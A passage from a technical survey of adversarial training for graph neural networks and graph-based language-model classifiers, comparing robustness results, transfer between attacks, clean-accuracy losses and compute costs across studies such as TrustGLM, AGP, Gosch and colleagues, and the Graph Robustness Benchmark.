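Some newer systems pass information from a graph to a large language model, which then predicts the class. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tried adversarial training on two of them, LLaGA and GraphPrompter. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a sequence of embeddings, and a small network called a projector translates them for the language model. GraphPrompter processes the neighbourhood with a graph network before using a projector.

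Adversarial training perturbed the input to LLaGA's projector or to GraphPrompter's graph network, using either a single gradient step or PGD. It updated only the projector in LLaGA, but both the graph network and the projector in GraphPrompter. The test attacks changed edges selected using a surrogate GCN. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent.

| Model | Training | Clean | NETTACK | PR-BCD, single nodes | PR-BCD, whole graph |
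|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | Ordinary | 87.8 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 74.9 |
| | One step | 88.8 | 47.6 | 59.2 | 74.5 |
| | PGD | 88.2 | 36.5 | 62.6 | 73.4 |
| GraphPrompter | Ordinary | 67.7 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| | One step | 72.7 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 69.2 |
| | PGD | 70.7 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

GraphPrompter improved under every attack, though much of the gain also appears on the clean graph. LLaGA mostly got worse, and PGD training lowered its score by 13.5 points under NETTACK. One possible reason is that a projector can't change which neighbours LLaGA reads, while GraphPrompter's graph network can at least change how it processes them. Results also varied between datasets, and both models declined significantly on ogbn-products.

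Training on altered text worked better against attacks on text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues replaced words in the training papers with near-synonyms, then added the versions that fooled the model to the training set. Under the same attack on Cora, LLaGA's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 67.9% and GraphPrompter's from 41.5% to 49.8%. This is data augmentation with a fixed set of attacks, because training did not compute new ones as the model changed.

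Text attacks did the most damage in these tests. By contrast, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that altered text did much less harm than altered edges, and sometimes improved accuracy. But those attacks came before training, and the language model only helped prepare the input for the graph network that made the prediction.

### Adversarial graph prompting

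Adversarial graph prompting (AGP) tests how few weights have to change, because it freezes a pre-trained graph network and trains only small prompts and a classifier. In their January 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed the prompt at layer $l$ as

$$P^{(l)}=\mathrm{BatchNorm}\big(\sigma(X^{(l)}W_d^{(l)})\,W_u^{(l)}\big).$$

The matrix $W_d^{(l)}$ compresses each atom's 300 numbers to 64, $\sigma$ is an activation function, and $W_u^{(l)}$ expands the result back to 300. The layer then receives $X^{(l)}+P^{(l)}$. The prompt depends on the features that reach the layer, so it can respond to an attack that changes them. According to the paper, AGP trains 2.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

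Under the joint attack on bonds and features, AGP's average ROC-AUC fell by 4.4 points from 73.3% on clean molecules, while that of ordinary full fine-tuning fell by 14.5 points from 71.9%. AGP also helped against feature changes alone, raising the result on the HIV dataset from 66.9% to 75.6%.

The five rival methods all used ordinary training, so comparing against them does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. An ablation on two datasets does, by keeping the prompts and changing only the training loss. The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent.

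| Training loss | BACE, clean | BACE, attacked | Tox21, clean | Tox21, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean molecules only | 81.5 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 62.5 |
| Attacked molecules only | 78.7 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Clean, attacked and consistency | 82.9 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 74.0 |

The consistency loss penalises differences between the clean and attacked predictions. Prompts trained only on clean molecules gave little protection. Training on attacked molecules added 23 points under attack on BACE and 10 on Tox21. The other two losses mainly restored clean accuracy.

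This is unusually direct evidence that adversarial training itself caused the gain, at least against the kind of attack used in training. It also shows that a model can benefit without retraining most of its weights. Even when the prompt module compressed each atom to a single number, AGP beat ordinary full fine-tuning on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not try adversarial training that updates all the weights, so it is unclear whether freezing the network helps or limits robustness.

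## Transfer to unseen attacks and the costs in accuracy, time and memory

Zhang and colleagues tested AGP with the kind of attack they had used to train it, and most of the studies above tested their own methods the same way. A real attacker might use a larger budget, search for edges in another way or add new nodes. Training against a stronger attack takes more computation and sometimes lowers clean accuracy.

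### Larger and smaller budgets

Xu and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora against PGD at four budgets and then attacked each model with PGD at several budgets. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Training | Clean graph | Attack on 5% of edges | Attack on 10% | Attack on 15% | Attack on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| PGD at 5% | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
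| PGD at 10% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| PGD at 15% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| PGD at 20% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

Training against attacks that change 5% of edges protects well against attacks of that size but hardly at all against larger ones. When the attacker changes 10% of edges, the model trained at 5% has an error of 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for the undefended model and 26.4% for the model trained at 10%. Training at 10% transfers better to larger attacks, still lowering the error by 3 to 4 points when the attacker changes 15% or 20% of edges.

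Training at the largest budget, 20%, gives barely lower error against 5% attacks than ordinary training does (26.5% compared with 27.9%). Every graph within the 5% budget is also within the 20% budget, but training at 20% only limits the error on the worst graph in the larger set (33.5% here), and the error at 5% can be anything up to that. Averaged over the five columns, the error is lowest for the models trained at 10% and 15%, at just under 28%. Xu and colleagues recommend 10% because it reduces clean accuracy less.

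The grid is hard to reconcile with the later finding that self-training produced most of the robustness in this method. If self-training did, the model trained at 5% should keep some of its protection at higher attack budgets, but it keeps almost none. This evidence is inconclusive because the grid doesn't include the spread between runs and comes from a transductive test.

### From one edge attack to another

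Gosch and colleagues trained models against attacks with node limits (LR-BCD) and without (PR-BCD), then tested every model against both attacks in the inductive setting. The next table shows GPRGNN's accuracy in per cent, with 25% of edges attacked. All three versions used self-training.

| Graph | Training attack | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 82.7 | 67.6 | 60.8 |
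| | LR-BCD | 82.5 | 70.0 | 60.9 |
| | PR-BCD | 79.9 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| Cora-ML | None | 84.6 | 65.5 | 54.9 |
| | LR-BCD | 83.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| | PR-BCD | 82.5 | 76.7 | 69.0 |
| Citeseer | None | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |
| Pubmed | None | 79.1 | 61.8 | 50.8 |
| | LR-BCD | 80.5 | 74.7 | 59.9 |
| | PR-BCD | 80.4 | 76.3 | 68.8 |

Gosch and colleagues point out that on Citeseer each version does best against the attack it was trained against. On the other three graphs, the version trained against PR-BCD does best against both attacks, although its lead under LR-BCD is only about 2 points. Protection carries over well from PR-BCD to LR-BCD because PR-BCD can choose any graph that LR-BCD can. It carries over less well in the other direction. Under PR-BCD, models trained against LR-BCD score 3 to 9 points lower than models trained against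 PR-BCD, and on Cora they do no better than self-training alone. Someone who trains with node limits therefore needs to be fairly confident that real attackers face such limits.

LR-BCD and PR-BCD are closely related, so this is an easy test of transfer. Li and colleagues ran a harder one, comparing several kinds of adversarial training under two attacks on single nodes. The table gives accuracy on the attacked nodes in per cent.

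| Training | Cora, NETTACK | Cora, PGD | Pubmed, NETTACK | Pubmed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Random edge dropping | 6.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Edge changes chosen by PGD | 10.1 | 45.2 | 8.6 | 62.3 |
| Batch virtual adversarial training (BVAT) | 12.3 | 23.6 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| GraphVAT | 10.4 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| LAT-GCN | 6.7 | 18.8 | 4.4 | 14.7 |

PGD training raised accuracy on Cora by 38 points under PGD attack but by only 5 under NETTACK. BVAT and GraphVAT, which perturb features, did slightly better than PGD training against NETTACK on Cora and Pubmed, but on Cora they scored only 12.3% and 10.4%. LAT-GCN barely helped, and on Citeseer it scored slightly below the ordinary GCN (6.0% versus 6.3%).

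PGD training seems to have taught the model to resist the edges that PGD tends to choose, which may be why it failed against NETTACK. The size of the attack doesn't explain the failure, because the NETTACK and PGD attacks used for testing both had a budget equal to the target's degree. That is four changes for a typical paper on Cora, while the training attack could make about 250 across the graph. NETTACK's focus on a single node doesn't explain it either, since the PGD attack used for testing also changed the target's own edges.

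The 45.2% greatly overstates the model's robustness. PGD could have made the same edge changes as NETTACK, so a perfect search would have lowered accuracy to 10.1% or less.

The test has limits. Li and colleagues computed both attacks on an ordinary GCN, so an adaptive attack could lower all the scores further. The attack budget, equal to the target's degree, is severe because it allows the attacker to delete all the target's true citations. The PGD training used ten attack steps per update instead of the original 20, which may have weakened it. The test was also transductive, and Li and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, SAT.

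Transfer between attacks on the whole graph looks better. Xu and colleagues found that their PGD-trained GCN also resisted a greedy attack and the version of PGD that targets the margin between classes. When Gosch and colleagues attacked 25% of edges in Citeseer with PGD, GPRGNN scored 64.8% after self-training and training against PR-BCD, and 57.6% after ordinary training. Under the random attack DICE, the scores were 73.1% and 70.9%. In all these tests, the attacker could make the same types of change as in training, under the same kind of overall budget.

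### Attacks that add new nodes

An attacker who injects a node chooses its features as well as its edges. Take the three-node graph a–b–c with features 1, 0 and −2, where node a has a score of 0.083. Attach a new node with feature $z$ to a, and the score becomes

$$0.117+0.340\,z.$$

Any $z$ below about −0.34 changes a's class. With $z=-2$, the same feature as node c, the score falls to −0.564, lower than the −0.333 from adding the edge a–c. Training on changed edges between existing nodes never exposes the model to this kind of neighbour.

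*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test for injection attacks. The test is inductive, meaning that the test nodes are withheld during training. In an earlier competition, KDD Cup 2020, they were available, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones. Gosch and colleagues later developed this argument for inductive testing in detail.

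In the benchmark, the attacker can see the whole graph except the test labels, but not the defended model. Every attack except the simplest, which adds random nodes, therefore uses a surrogate model. The attacker may add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges and with features in a fixed range. To measure how a node's number of edges affects its vulnerability, Zheng and colleagues ranked the nodes by degree, removed the top and bottom 5%, split the rest into three equal groups and drew test nodes from each.

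Earlier adversarial training mostly perturbed the existing graph. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training also worked well when the training attack injected new nodes. They compared it with layer normalisation, which dampens extreme inputs by rescaling each node's values inside the network.

The table shows some of the accuracy results, in per cent, on grb-aminer, a citation graph of 659,574 papers. TDGIA was the strongest of the five attacks. TAGCN is a graph network that combines information from several distances.

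| Model | No attack, all test nodes | TDGIA, all test nodes | TDGIA, fewest links | TDGIA, most links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 68.0 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 75.0 |
| GAT, layer normalisation | 68.5 | 59.7 | 43.9 | 75.2 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 67.9 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| RobustGCN | 65.9 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 71.9 |
| RobustGCN, adversarial training | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 72.4 |
| TAGCN, layer normalisation | 64.9 | 59.1 | 54.6 | 68.9 |
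| TAGCN, adversarial training | 67.1 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 74.0 |

The attack barely reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained GAT. Its advantage over the plain GAT was largest at the nodes with the fewest links, at 17 points, and fell to 6 points in the middle group. At well-connected nodes, the attack did little harm to either model. The adversarially trained GAT scored between 67.7% and 68.0% under all five attacks, so its protection didn't depend on how the attacker chose the new nodes.

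The other models benefited much less. RobustGCN gained under 2 points. For TAGCN, layer normalisation did slightly better than adversarial training, though the adversarially trained model's score varied by 5 points between repeats of the attack. Layer normalisation is also far simpler, since it needs no attack during training. Both techniques generally improved robustness in plots covering all five of the benchmark's graphs.

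These results are more encouraging than FLAG's mixed results against injected nodes, but none of the benchmark's attackers adapted to the defence. Zheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public, and argue that a general defence should keep part of its robustness when the attacker knows something about it. Their test doesn't measure how much robustness the GAT would keep against such an attacker.

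### The cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. On graphs the loss is usually smaller and sometimes zero. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, clean error was 18.1% after ordinary training, about the same after adversarial training with a 5% perturbation budget, and 21.3% with a 20% budget.

The budget may explain the difference. The image attack alters every training image, whereas a 5% budget on Cora allows 271 edge changes for 2,708 papers, about one for every ten, so most papers keep their true citations in any training step. At 20% the attacker can make four times as many changes, and the model has to rely less on citations that are useful on the clean graph.

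Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Training at 10% raises clean error by 0.9 points and lowers error under an attack of the same size by 6.3 points, so it lowers average error if more than about one graph in eight is attacked. At 20%, the figures are 3.2 and 6.7 points, and the threshold is about one in three.

Gosch and colleagues also trained at a budget of 20%, but their GCN lost no clean accuracy on Cora. It scored 80.4% or 81.0%, depending on the training attack, compared with 80.5% for self-training alone. Their networks were larger, their attack was different, and they stopped training when the loss on attacked validation nodes stopped improving. Any of these differences could explain why only Xu and colleagues found a loss in accuracy.

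For GPRGNN, the choice of training attack mattered more. Compared with self-training alone, training against LR-BCD changed clean accuracy by between −1.3 and +1.4 points on the four small citation graphs, while training against PR-BCD lowered it by 1.1 to 2.8 points on three of them. The main tables of Gosch and colleagues compare with an ordinary GCN instead, which hides these losses because self-training and the better architecture also raise clean accuracy.

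On ogbn-arxiv, without self-training, adversarial training lowered APPNP's clean accuracy by 2.4 points and GPRGNN's by 1.0 to 1.6 points, depending on the training attack. On Squirrel, GPRGNN lost about 2 points.

SAT's effect on clean accuracy depends on the model. Li and colleagues applied it to two linear variants of the GCN. For SGC, which drops the ReLU, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on Cora and rose by 0.4 to 0.7 on the other three graphs. For S²GC, which averages the results of different numbers of propagation steps, it fell by 1.3 points on Cora and 0.9 on Cora-ML. For a GCN trained with SAT on Cora, they report 85.2% in one table and 84.7% in another, against 86.6% without SAT, so differences of half a point mean little.

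FLAG raised clean accuracy in most cases but lowered it in a few, such as on ogbn-proteins. But its perturbations are small, and Kong and colleagues tuned them for clean accuracy, so the gains don't show that training strong enough to resist an attacker would leave clean accuracy intact.

### Time and memory

The most useful common unit of computation is the number of passes through the network per weight update. A forward pass computes the predictions, and a backward pass computes gradients. The counts below follow from each method's algorithm and leave out small extra steps, such as evaluating the graphs sampled at the end of an edge attack.

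| Training | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 88 minutes for a GAT on ogbn-products (100 epochs) | – |
| FLAG | 3 | 3 | 91 minutes for the same GAT, with fewer epochs | Adds one perturbation the size of the feature matrix |
| PGD on features, 8 steps | 9 | 9 | – | Similar to FLAG |
| PGD on edges, 20 steps | 21 | 21 | 1,000 updates on Cora, against 200 for ordinary training | Multiple terabytes on ogbn-arxiv (estimate) |
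| Against LR-BCD, 20 steps | 21 | 21 | About 10 seconds per epoch on ogbn-arxiv | Under 20 GB on ogbn-arxiv |
| SAT | 3 | 2 | Plotted only | Adds one perturbation the size of the kept eigenvectors |

Ordinary training took 88 minutes and FLAG took 91 on the same dataset and graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 2080Ti). The times are close because Kong and colleagues ran FLAG for fewer epochs to make up for each update needing three times as many passes. This shortened run reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training and 81.8% for full FLAG, so it kept about half of FLAG's gain while taking about the same time as ordinary training.

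Kong and colleagues argue that methods based on virtual adversarial training need at least twice the GPU memory of ordinary training, because they process a clean and a perturbed loss together. FLAG processes its three perturbations one at a time and stores only the running total of the gradients, but it still ran out of memory on Penn94 in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Xu and colleagues' method, which uses PGD on edges, makes 21 forward and 21 backward passes per update. Over 1,000 updates, that is 21,000 of each, about 105 times as many as ordinary training with 200 updates. Each pass also takes more computation because they doubled the hidden layer to 32 units and the attack uses a variable for every pair of nodes.

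Memory is the harder limit, because it grows with the square of the number of nodes. A full matrix of node pairs, at four bytes per entry, takes about 29 megabytes for Cora, 1.6 gigabytes for Pubmed and 115 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv. Backpropagation keeps several arrays of that size, and Gosch and colleagues estimate that it would need multiple terabytes on ogbn-arxiv.

Zheng and colleagues note that two rival defences, GNNGuard and the low-rank defence, also need dense matrices and don't scale to their larger graphs, whereas adversarial training and layer normalisation do scale to them.

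**LR-BCD** works on a random block of pairs, which removes the memory problem but leaves the repeated passes. The 21 passes in the table are an undercount, because Gosch and colleagues also attacked the validation nodes after every update, again with 20 steps, to decide when to stop. This roughly doubles the work. At 10 seconds per epoch, the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours.

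Li and colleagues count two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass for SAT. However, the last backward pass goes through all three losses, so it takes about three times as much computation as a pass through one. SAT also needs an initial eigendecomposition, and a new one whenever the graph changes. Once trained, the models produced by most of the other methods run as fast as ordinary ones.

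The low-rank approximation greatly reduces computation compared with a dense matrix, as Li and colleagues say, but most GCN implementations store only the edges that exist. On Pubmed, spreading one feature across the graph takes about 108,000 multiplications with the original edges and self-loops, and about 5.9 million with 150 eigenvectors. On Cora, using 30 eigenvectors increases the number of multiplications about 12-fold. The difference in running time is probably much smaller, because graphics cards handle dense multiplication efficiently.

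Their plot of training times on one machine is the closest thing to a direct comparison of several methods. On the three smaller graphs, SAT took slightly longer per epoch than random edge dropping and much less time than the other adversarial training methods. BVAT and GraphVAT took about the same time. PGD on edges and LAT-GCN were by far the slowest because both run an inner search at every update. LAT-GCN could save most of that time by using the exact formula for its inner maximum.

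The remaining time and memory figures in the table can't be compared directly. The FLAG times are for whole runs on a graph of 2.4 million nodes, the LR-BCD time is for one epoch on a graph of 169,343 nodes and a different graphics card (a V100), and the figures for PGD on edges are a count of updates and an estimate of memory. The methods also have different benefits. With FLAG, 91 minutes of training raised clean accuracy by about 1 point, while the hours of LR-BCD training were meant to make the model resistant to changed edges.
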